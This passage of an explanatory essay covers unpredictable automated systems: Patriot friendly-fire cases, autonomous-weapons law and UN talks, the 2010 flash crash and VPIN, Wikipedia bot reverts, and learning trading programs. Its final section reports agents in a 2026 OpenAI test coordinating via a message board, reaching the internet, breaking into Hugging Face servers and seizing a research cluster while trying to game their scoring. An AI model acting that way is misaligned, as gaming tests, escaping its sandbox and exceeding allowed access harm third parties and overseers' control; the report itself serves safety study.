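The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a general explanation of such disasters in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators foresee. Tight coupling means that each event quickly triggers the next, leaving little time or slack for anyone to step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they are frequent. Adding safety devices can make matters worse, because each one brings new interactions.

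The Tornado accident fits this description well. A hidden power fault, a delayed shipment of radios and overly general criteria had no obvious connection until an aircraft began its descent, and the Patriot crew then had a minute to react. But Perrow's theory is hard to test, because there is no agreed measure of complexity or coupling, and people tend to notice both after an accident. Other researchers studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are also complex and fast, and found organisations that had run them for years with very few serious accidents. They credited constant training, open reporting of mistakes and a habit of looking for problems. The Patriot crew had no such preparation for false alarms, so the case doesn't show that the accident was inevitable.

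Scharre applied Perrow's theory to weapons that attack without human approval in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He starts from the assumption that any such weapon will sometimes fail, and asks how much damage it could do before someone stopped it. In a simplified form, the number of wrong attacks is

N × r × t,

where N is the number of weapons with the same fault, r is how many wrong attacks each makes per hour once conditions trigger the fault, and t is the time until people notice and intervene. Fifty weapons that each make two wrong attacks an hour, and that people stop after half an hour, make 50. A person who has to approve each attack can break this chain. One soldier may make the same mistake as the machine, but fifty soldiers are unlikely to make it in the same half-hour, and some of them will hear about the first error before they act.

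Here the Patriot cases support Scharre only in part. The crew at the controls in Kuwait still launched the missile, because they had no independent information with which to question the computer. Scharre accepts that nominal control achieves little if operators trust the machine uncritically. Although everyone knew about the Tornado within hours, a Patriot shot down a second jet ten days later, so t can be long even when people are in charge.

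He also considers what happens when rival weapons respond to each other. Each side can test its own weapons together, but not against the enemy's, whose software is secret. Two systems that are safe in isolation might therefore escalate a minor incident faster than commanders could follow, much as trading programs have amplified each other's moves on financial markets. This remains a conjecture, since no clear case is public. The encounter near Najaf shows the basic mechanism with a human on one side, because the pilot took a machine's defensive action for an attack and responded with a missile.

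### Outcomes that nobody foresaw

A team led by the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo took up the same difficulty in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security: The Predictability Problem* (2022). Their "predictability problem" covers correct outcomes as well as errors. An outcome is unpredictable in their sense if people could not have foreseen it when they deployed the system, even if it follows logically from how the system works.

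This distinction fits Patriot, although it was a much older kind of program. The computer classified the Tornado according to its criteria, and an engineer could have predicted the result by comparing those criteria with the flight plan, but no one had done so. This comparison is harder for systems that learn from data, because they may have no list of criteria to check. Taddeo and colleagues also trace unpredictability to the way people and machines work together, so testing the machine alone is not enough.

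They propose that armed forces be allowed to use systems that are not fully predictable if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. This principle comes from industrial safety and means reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit. It gives officials a procedure but leaves them to decide what "reasonably" means. Courts and inspectors can review such decisions in peacetime industry, but in war the people who bear the risk are often foreign civilians who have no say in it.

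### Why the law of war depends on foresight

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires people planning an attack to forecast its effects. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises the three main duties. Distinction requires attackers to fire only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids attacks that would cause excessive harm to civilians, and precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to avoid such harm.

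The rules on attacks in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, depend on what the attacker can expect. The treaty bans attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as it requires. Its proportionality rule compares the civilian harm that an attack may be "expected" to cause with the military advantage "anticipated". A commander can't make that comparison without knowing whether a weapon has a 1% or a 50% chance of hitting the house next door. An autonomous weapon makes this harder because, as Anews notes, the person who activates it may not know which target it will strike, or when or where.

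In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and monitors respect for this law, called on states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for restrictions on the rest.

The United States has relied on its own rules. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Developers must test the weapons in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, and show that they work as anticipated. The weapons must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break it off or request instructions.

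The testing requirement addresses the kind of failure seen in 2003. It can't fully prevent another, because testers have to guess what the next war will be like. A realistic test of Patriot in 2002 would have needed a battery without its radios, aircraft with hidden faults, radars too close together, and thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile. The directive's limits on time and area do not depend on such guesses.

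### How the word "predictable" left the draft

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts drew up elements for a possible agreement.

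The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), came close to the idea of predictability without using the word "predictable". It would have prohibited the use of a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. It also called for states to test such weapons with realistic simulations and to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission, for example by learning during use. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, some participants complained that wording on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing even though states had agreed to it.

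The chair restored the reference to predictability in 2026, and delegates argued about it for days that September. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript, records the chair explaining that a weapon's operation and effects should both be predictable. Pakistan's delegate made the most careful case for this, arguing that people can judge beforehand whether an attack will be lawful only if they can anticipate the system's behaviour, and that their judgement is useful only if the system behaves consistently. The delegate added that investigators also need to reconstruct afterwards what the system did and why. Russia's delegate, who had spoken earlier, said that his delegation still did not understand exactly what the concepts meant or how they would work in practice.

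The group adopted the final text on the night of 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that it removes all references to the disputed terms predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting a week later, Austria's delegate complains that a few delegations made fundamental changes at the last minute. The chair is more positive, saying that the text still requires human judgement and control, and that its measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. This requirement preserves part of the idea of predictability, but a person can understand how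 a weapon works and still be unable to forecast what it will do in a particular place.

The members met again in November to decide what to do with the text. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, and seven of them, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed formal treaty negotiations, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). Early on 21 November, after overnight talks, the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may also recommend whether it should be binding. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons.

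### The case against a predictability rule

The governments that oppose a new rule mostly argue that existing law is sufficient. The US delegate said in September that his government could accept the concepts of anticipating and limiting effects, but not a new prohibition that duplicated existing ones. At an earlier session, the United States wanted the group to spell out what current law requires of these weapons, because vaguer standards would vary with each state's policies (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). The argument has some merit, because an attack is probably already unlawful if the commander cannot foresee what the weapon will hit. The United States and Türkiye also have a legal reason for caution, since they are not parties to Additional Protocol I. Türkiye's delegate said for the record that the references to human control created no new standard (United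 Nations).

But existing law specifies the result an attacker must achieve and leaves each state to decide what evidence is enough. The Patriot crew followed their rules of engagement, and the flaws lay in decisions others made months or years earlier about criteria, training and equipment. A specific rule could govern those decisions more easily than a general duty to take care during an attack.

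Another objection is that soldiers are also unpredictable, yet they are allowed to fight. They panic, take revenge and misread what they see. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that machines might eventually obey the law better than soldiers do, since they need not fire first to protect themselves. Russia's delegate also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. If a machine hit fewer civilians than soldiers did in the same conditions, it would be hard to justify banning it just because its remaining errors were difficult to foresee. But machines running the same software could all make the same mistake at once, and a comparison of averages leaves out this risk. Soldiers are less likely to all make the same mistake, and commanders know from experience how people behave under fire. No army yet has data on autonomous weapons comparable to Waymo's crash record, so the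 claim that they are safer is mostly a forecast.

Armed forces also want to be unpredictable to the enemy, who might otherwise evade a weapon or imitate the signals that it attacks. In principle, a commander can know what a weapon will and won't strike, as he or she needs to, without the enemy knowing its route or timing. In practice, secrecy also keeps information from people on the same side. The Tornado's crew might have been safer if those who planned its route had known how a Patriot battery classified a descending object.

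The most difficult objection is that nobody has said how predictable a weapon must be. In the United Nations transcript of a later session, Australia's delegate wanted systems to be "sufficiently or adequately" predictable. Singapore's delegate agreed, noting that the United Arab Emirates had asked what standard would apply. The British delegate said the terms have no distinct legal meaning. The delegate from Ukraine, which uses such weapons in a war of survival, called the requirement common sense because any responsible user wants a reliable system.

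Replacing vague words like "adequately" with a number would not easily solve this problem. Suppose the rule allowed one wrong attack per million encounters. If each of 60 Patriot units had encountered each of 41,000 flights, which is certainly an overestimate, there would have been about 2.5 million encounters, and the rule would have permitted both shootdowns. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon met this standard, testers would need about three million realistic encounters without an error. The vaguer wording at least allows a stricter standard in a city than in the open sea.

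### Limits on targets, area and time

Many of the proposals limit what a weapon can do, because nobody can predict everything it might do. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the experts' 2023 report called on states to limit targets, duration and scope. The December 2025 draft added a limit on the number of attacks a weapon may make on its own. The draft also suggested confining autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects, and equipping them to shut down or destroy themselves.

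A simple model shows how much such limits can achieve. Suppose that a weapon searches an area of A square kilometres for T hours. Civilian vehicles that resemble its target enter at a rate of ρ per square kilometre per hour, and it wrongly attacks a share q of them. The expected number of wrong attacks is

ρ × A × T × q.

If ρ is 0.05, the results are as follows.

| Share of similar civilian vehicles it attacks | 100 km² for 10 hours | 10 km² for 1 hour |
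|---|---|---|
| 2%, as measured in tests | 1 | 0.01 |
| 100%, because conditions differ from the tests | 50 | 0.5 |

The tighter limits cut the expected harm a hundredfold without any improvement in the weapon. More importantly, they still work when the tests were misleading. If a commander relies on the measured 2% and it turns out to be completely wrong, the result is 50 wrong attacks in the first case and most likely none or one in the second, with a maximum of two if the weapon can make only two attacks. Smaller areas and shorter times also make forecasting easier, because someone can look at ten square kilometres and form a reasonable view of who will be there in the next hour.

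Limits on the type of target are weaker than they appear, because they depend on the weapon's ability to recognise the target. In the Tornado case, the computer classified an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which would have been a lawful target, and the crew responded to that classification. Restricting a weapon to warships or radars works better than restricting it to "military vehicles", since few civilian objects resemble warships or radars. But only limits on area, time and number hold regardless of how the weapon classifies what it detects.

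These limits make weapons less effective, especially defensive systems. A missile battery's crew can't choose when the enemy will fire, so a battery that operates for only one hour a day is useless, and an enemy could defeat a cap of two launches by firing three missiles. For such weapons, it is often easier to control who enters the area. The British inquiry found that the Tornado might have taken a different route if planners had allowed for the Patriot batteries' likely arcs of fire. An air force can route its own pilots around a danger area, but civilians may not know the area is dangerous or may be unable to leave it.

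## Cyber: trading programs and the flash crash of 2010

The fear that rival weapons could escalate an incident faster than commanders can follow has a precedent in finance. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a leading index of American share prices fell by more than 5% in under five minutes and recovered almost as quickly, though no news explained either change. Competing firms' trading programs had been responding to one another, and most were doing what their owners intended.

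### Thirty-six minutes in May

The flash crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Traders buy and sell it electronically on an exchange run by CME Group in Chicago. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the afternoon's events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

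Prices were already volatile that day. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, but this time it took about 20 minutes. The regulators did not name the company, but according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), other reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas.

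The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and seldom hold a contract for long.

| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The selling program starts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, and end up with only about 200 more than before |
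| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1% of the morning's level; the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price stabilises and then rises |
| 2:51 | The selling program finishes, having sold more than half of its contracts after the pause |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price |

In the half-second before the pause, the price dropped 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, on sales of only 1,100 contracts, according to CME Group's testimony on the crash.

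Individual shares were still falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many firms' programs had automatically stopped trading because prices were moving abnormally. This was a sensible run-time safeguard for each firm, but it removed buyers from the whole market at once, much as Waymo's stopped cars blocked San Francisco's streets. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, but orders went to other exchanges, where few buyers were left. According to CME Group's account, shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent at 2:47:54. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

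### How selling in proportion to volume can feed itself

Large sellers often tie their sales to trading volume, because a busy market can usually absorb more. This rule fails when the volume is mostly the same contracts changing hands repeatedly.

Suppose that other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute and that the program sells 9% of the previous minute's total. Each contract it sells then changes hands m times, including the first sale, before a long-term buyer keeps it. If V is the volume in a given minute,

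V(now) = 10,000 + 0.09 × m × V(one minute earlier).

If volume starts at 10,000, the program sells the following number of contracts in each minute:

| Minute | m = 1 | m = 6 | m = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 2,922 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,867 | 5,280 |
| 10 | 989 | 1,952 | 13,038 |

With m = 1, the program settles at selling just under 1,000 contracts a minute. With m = 6, it sells about twice as fast, although no more long-term buyers have arrived. Once m exceeds 1/0.09, or about 11, each sale generates more than enough volume to trigger another, and the selling accelerates until the program runs out of contracts.

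The danger depended on both the 9% the seller chose and m, which resulted from the behaviour of other firms' programs, so no one could have found it by checking any single program. Real volume also has other causes, and this model leaves out prices. But a price limit in the selling program would have broken the loop whatever the value of m.

### Who bought and who sold

CME gave the regulators a record of every E-mini trade, including the accounts on both sides. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used this record to sort more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They classed an account as an intermediary if it traded often but kept its holdings small. They called the 16 most active intermediaries "High Frequency Traders" and the rest "Market Makers".

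| Group | Share of volume, 3 to 5 May | Share of volume, 6 May | Largest net holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders | 34.2% | 28.6% | About 4,000 contracts |
| Market Makers | 10.5% | 9.0% | About 1,500 contracts |

Together, these intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund was selling. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. A group that Kirilenko and colleagues call Opportunistic Traders bought most of the difference. Many of them were probably arbitrageurs, who buy the E-mini when it is cheap and sell the corresponding shares at the same time. Their trades kept the E-mini's price from falling even faster but passed the selling pressure on to the stock market.

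Kirilenko and colleagues measured how the fastest programs' holdings changed from second to second as prices moved. They found the same relationship during the crash as on the previous days, whereas the Market Makers' pattern changed. Someone who had studied the fastest programs on an ordinary day could therefore have predicted fairly well how they would respond to falling prices and still have failed to foresee the crash, which makes it an unusually clear example of emergent behaviour.

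In the 2014 version of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. On normal days, prices tended to rise in the second after these traders bought. When they sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, prices dropped significantly, though the timing alone doesn't prove that their sales caused the drop.

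### The dispute over the cause

CME Group (2010) rejected the emphasis on the large sale, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes a similar defence from Waddell & Reed, which added that the price had risen during part of its trade.

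Comparing the sale with trading volume understates its size, because a contract that ten firms pass along counts ten times. The sale was far larger than the 6,000 contracts that the intermediaries were willing to hold. A better argument in the program's defence is that it sold about 40,000 contracts after the pause, while prices were rising. A sale of this size and speed was therefore not enough by itself to cause a crash, which also depended on who was available to buy.

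In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. His program placed large sell orders just above the market price and moved them away whenever the price approached. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but his orders are highly unlikely to have caused the crash. He had switched the program off about five minutes before the trading pause, and he used the technique on many other days without a comparable result. His orders may still have weakened the market earlier that afternoon.

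In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) offer an explanation for the missing buyers. A seller in Chicago can normally reach investors throughout the stock market, because arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell the shares elsewhere. If that link breaks, the seller has to rely on whoever is trading in Chicago. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, they report that prices on different markets stopped matching just before the crash, and that the first shares to show this were also the first to crash. They call their evidence suggestive, because the mismatch could have been either a cause of the crash or an early symptom of it.

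*Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, by Ananth Madhavan, also found that fragmentation helps explain which securities had extreme price movements. These explanations are reasonably consistent with each other. The large sale was probably the trigger, and the intermediaries' limited capacity and the loss of arbitrage explain why it did so much damage.

### The measure that seemed to give warning

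Within months of the crash, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara said they could have predicted it using VPIN, an estimate of how one-sided trading has become. In *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (2012), they present VPIN as an indicator of volatility that arises when intermediaries keep losing money to better-informed traders. These intermediaries may stop trading, which leaves the market without buyers.

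To compute VPIN, one divides trading into "buckets" of equal volume, 40,000 contracts each in the main version. Every trade has a buyer and a seller, but usually one of them was in a hurry and accepted the other's price. VPIN is the average, over the last 50 buckets, of

|contracts bought in a hurry − contracts sold in a hurry| / 40,000.

A bucket with 26,000 hurried purchases and 14,000 hurried sales scores 0.3, because the difference of 12,000 is 0.3 of the total. On 6 May, VPIN rose from below 0.40 in early trading to about 0.53 just before the crash. Its inventors said that by 2:30 it had reached its highest level in the history of the E-mini.

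Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated VPIN from complete trading records for January 2008 to July 2010. They found that it reached its record high only after the crash. It had exceeded its pre-crash level on 26 (4.3%) of the earlier days, or about once a month. An alarm set at that level would have given 26 false warnings of a flash crash before the real one.

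Andersen and Bondarenko also found a flaw in the calculation. The public records didn't show who was in a hurry, so the original method used price changes as a proxy. If the price rose during a minute, all contracts traded in that minute counted as purchases, and if it fell, all counted as sales. If each minute's direction is as random as a coin toss, then at 1,000 contracts a minute, a bucket contains 40 minutes, whose directions largely cancel out, and the average score is 0.125. At 10,000 contracts a minute, a bucket contains only four minutes and the average score is 0.375, so VPIN triples simply because trading is busier. When they replaced the minutes with blocks of equal volume, high VPIN readings went with lower volatility instead of higher.

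In *VPIN and the Flash Crash: A Rejoinder*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied that their critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate". By then they preferred a newer way of classifying trades. They also argued that VPIN had stayed above its 99th percentile for more than an hour before the crash.

In *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, Andersen and Bondarenko (2013) answered that they had tested the newer version too, and that it had exceeded its pre-crash level on 49 earlier days. They also showed that a 99% level is less rare than it sounds, because VPIN produces about 50 readings a day and the highest 1% can be spread over many days. The newer version reached that level on 3.1% of days, about eight times a year. VPIN's inventors had suggested that regulators might halt trading at the 90% level, which would have stopped trading on about 16% of days.

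The VIX, an index of expected volatility derived from option prices, gave a stronger signal than the newer, more complex VPIN. At 2:00, the ratio of the VIX to its average for the previous month was near its 99th percentile, while VPIN was near its 80th. Andersen and Bondarenko argue that a new indicator should do better than information everyone already has, though they don't claim that the VIX can predict crashes.

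Their rebuttal of the central claim is convincing, because VPIN's level before the crash was not exceptional. VPIN may still help track volatility, but busy and volatile periods tend to continue anyway. A single crash is also too little evidence to validate any alarm, especially one whose designers already knew when it should have gone off.

### Wikipedia's bots

Trading programs can harm each other's results because they compete for money, but programs with a shared purpose can also work against each other. Wikipedia's bots, programs that do repetitive editing, all exist to improve the encyclopedia. In 2014, they made about 15% of the edits across all languages. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), Tsvetkova and colleagues examined ten years of edits in 13 languages, counting reverts, edits that undo an earlier one, as signs of disagreement. Over the ten years, bots on the English Wikipedia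 reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, compared with three times for people reverting other people. Some pairs of bots undid each other's work for years. The paper's journal publication in 2017 led to news stories about bot wars.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing conflict and cooperation between automated software agents in Wikipedia*, examined what the bots were doing when they made these reverts. Suppose that page A automatically sends readers to page B. Editors rename B as C, and a bot updates A to point to C. A year later, editors restore the old name, and another bot points A back to B. Page A is now identical to an earlier version, so the second bot's edit appears in the log as a revert of the first's. Yet both edits were correct, because each bot was following a name change made by human editors.

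Geiger and Halfaker classified the reverts by the short summaries that bots attach to their edits. On English articles, Geiger and Halfaker found these proportions:

| Type of revert between bots | Share |
|---|---|
| Updating links between different language editions | 49% |
| Fixing redirects, as in the example | 45% |
| Identified fights | 1.39% |
| Unclassified | 1.07% |

The remaining few per cent were of other types. Across all languages, at most 3.5% of the reverts looked like possible conflicts, and that figure includes every unclassified case. The identified conflicts show that well-meant programs can get stuck undoing each other's work, but this is rare.

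*Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) still describes pairs of bots reverting each other for years without anyone noticing. It also reports that other bots revert about 2% of bot edits in some languages. If 1.39% of those reverts are fights, they affect about three bot edits in 10,000. This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different data.

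A log records what each program did, but we also need to know what each was meant to do to tell whether two programs were in conflict. The same problem arises in markets, where VPIN's critics and inventors disagreed largely about how to infer traders' intentions from prices and volumes. Honest traders also cancel most of their orders, so prosecutors could not show that Sarao was spoofing from a log of cancellations alone. They also used his emails about how he wanted his software to work.

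### Pauses, price bands and order limits

The most successful measure on 6 May was an automatic pause in trading, which required no forecast. CME's system stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds if a cascade of automatic orders would carry the price more than six points beyond its last level. During the pause, traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place. Trading then restarted with an auction, and the price later rose by more than 40 points. The timing and the return of buyers make it likely that the pause caused the recovery, though one event can't prove it.

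CME now also pauses trading when a price moves too far within a set time, as CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes. After the crash, the company urged regulators to require similar pauses in every market. Markets clearly needed to coordinate, because Accenture's shares kept falling elsewhere after New York slowed its trading.

Since 2013, American exchanges have applied common price bands to individual shares. For most of the day, a large company's shares can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes, so a share that has averaged $40 can't sell for one cent. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops everywhere for five minutes.

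On 24 August 2015, these bands triggered 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. E-mini trading had already reached its 5% limit and paused before the stock market opened, according to an SEC report reposted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The bands prevented one-cent trades, but arbitrageurs can't easily price a fund when many of the shares it holds aren't trading. A pause that protects one security can therefore weaken the arbitrage that keeps the prices of others consistent.

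Pauses can also provoke the selling they are meant to stop. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt when its main index fell by 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. Investors who feared being unable to sell rushed to sell before the index reached the second limit. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and the authorities then withdrew the rule. The two limits were probably too close together. American rules stop the whole market only at 7%, and again at 13% and 20%. In March 2020, the 7% limit stopped trading on four days, and the market did not reach the 13% limit on any of them.

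Pre-trade limits block an order before it reaches the market, for example because it is too large or its price is absurd. The SEC has required brokers to have such controls since 2011, but they fail if the limits are set too loosely. National Law Review lists a $12.5 million fine on Merrill Lynch for failed controls. The broker had allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day. In 2022, a Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created an order for $444 billion. Controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the rest reached a selling program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order.

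A limit on price, or on how fast the program could sell, would have been more useful in 2010 than a limit on order size. The program divided the sale into many small orders, so a size limit might not have stopped it. Brokers can set these limits without knowing what other firms' programs will do.

### Simulating the traders

Regulators can also look for dangerous combinations of programs in an agent-based simulation, an artificial market in which many simple programs stand in for different traders. Each follows a rule, such as "buy if the price has fallen by 1%, but never hold more than 4,000 contracts". The simulator matches their orders as an exchange would, and their trades set the prices. Researchers can then rerun the afternoon of the crash with a slower seller or a longer pause in trading.

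In *An Agent Based Model of the E-Mini S&P 500* (2012), Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues gave simulated traders the speeds and market shares of the groups that Kirilenko and colleagues had identified. Within each group, the traders placed orders largely at random. The simulated prices shared several statistical properties with real ones, and adding a large selling program produced a crash. This result supports the regulators' explanation but doesn't exclude the others, since a different model might produce a similar crash through a loss of arbitrage.

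Forecasting a crash is harder than reproducing one. In the feedback loop above, selling levels off if each contract changes hands ten times but grows without limit if each changes hands twelve times. If researchers can estimate that number only to within 20%, they can't use the simulation to determine which will happen. The number also changes during a crisis, and trading firms keep their programs secret. Simulations are therefore more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting when crashes will occur. If a price limit on large selling programs prevents crashes under a wide range of assumptions, it is probably worth having even if none of the assumptions is exactly right.

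### Trading programs that learn

The programs of 2010 mostly followed rules that someone had written. Newer ones can develop strategies through trial and error, so their owners may not know them in advance. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put several such programs into a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would and earned higher profits as a result.

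This happened in two ways. In some settings, the programs learned to hold back as long as the others did, and to trade aggressively when prices suggested that one had stopped. In others, a program that lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck tended to avoid such trades afterwards, and because all the programs had the same bias in learning, they all became cautious. A regulator looking for an agreement between the firms would find none in either case.

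The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that wider use of AI could lead firms to take similar positions and sell at the same time under stress. It also warned that a program might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. The Committee did not report that either had happened.

In early experiments with language models, Hansen and Lee (2025), economists at the Federal Reserve, repeated classic studies of herding, in which each participant has some private information and sees what earlier participants did. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* reports that the models relied more on their own information than people did, and so followed the crowd less often. But models explicitly instructed to maximise profit could be induced to herd where that was the best strategy.

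Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, had language models trade with each other in a simulated stock market. The models consistently followed their instructions, whether told to look for undervalued shares or to follow price trends, and the market sometimes produced bubbles. This consistency makes a single trader easier to predict, but it also means that firms using similar instructions may all trade in the same direction at once. Testing one model at a time would miss this risk. A supervisor could test the models used by different firms on the same simulated fall in prices and count how many sell.

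## Cyber: AI agents on the internet and the incidents of 2026

The language models in those market experiments could only buy and sell, but a language-model agent can do far more. It combines a language model with a program that carries out the commands the model writes, such as running code or opening a web page, and returns the results so that the model can write the next command. This repeats until the task is finished or the agent runs out of time. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to.

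An agent's behavior is harder to specify than a car's. A car's software ultimately controls the steering, power and brakes, whereas an agent can issue any command its computer accepts. A user who asks an agent to "find out why this program is slow" hasn't specified which methods are acceptable. A carmaker can describe an operating domain by streets, weather and speed, but there is no comparable list for an agent with internet access. Developers also run thousands of copies of an agent at once, and the copies can affect one another through anything they share.

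A driverless car usually stops when it is stuck, but the agents in OpenAI's tests rarely gave up, even on impossible tasks, and some tried riskier methods as they kept working.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

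The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which gives each agent a program with a known weakness. The agent has to exploit that weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI expected each agent to work without access to other agents or the open internet. It had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents involved used an unreleased research model, and the rest used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

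OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 later took part in the attack. OpenAI's technical report records that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code.

OpenAI emphasises that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Many had already worked out their flags by cheating but assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They had read about such a check in the published description of ExploitGym, but OpenAI's version didn't include it, so the attack could not have improved their scores. A tester who knew the real scoring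 rule would have had no reason to expect an agent with the right flag to keep going, and could have predicted the attack only by knowing what the agents wrongly assumed about the test.

### The warning signs

The attack followed two months of smaller incidents, which OpenAI pieced together afterwards.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | In training, an agent that can't finish its task offline tries to reach the internet and fails | |
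| 12–13 May | Agents leave notes asking other agents for a missing file, and others find the notes | |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet | An internal team notices this and the message board |
| 27 June | Agents cause unusual network activity during an ExploitGym test | Staff trace the activity to the test but advise that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload a shared internal service | OpenAI takes the service offline and rebuilds it, which also erases the messages |
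| 7–8 July | Agents set up a new message board | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | |
| 19–20 July | Agents take control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert leads to an investigation, which finds the link to Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them should have led to an earlier response. The decision of 27 June is hard to excuse by saying that the warnings look clear only in hindsight, because staff had already connected the activity to agents using a message board. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the failure in early July did not know how significant the agents' messages were. The team that saw the message board in May could have predicted a new one much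 better than the people who restarted the tests.

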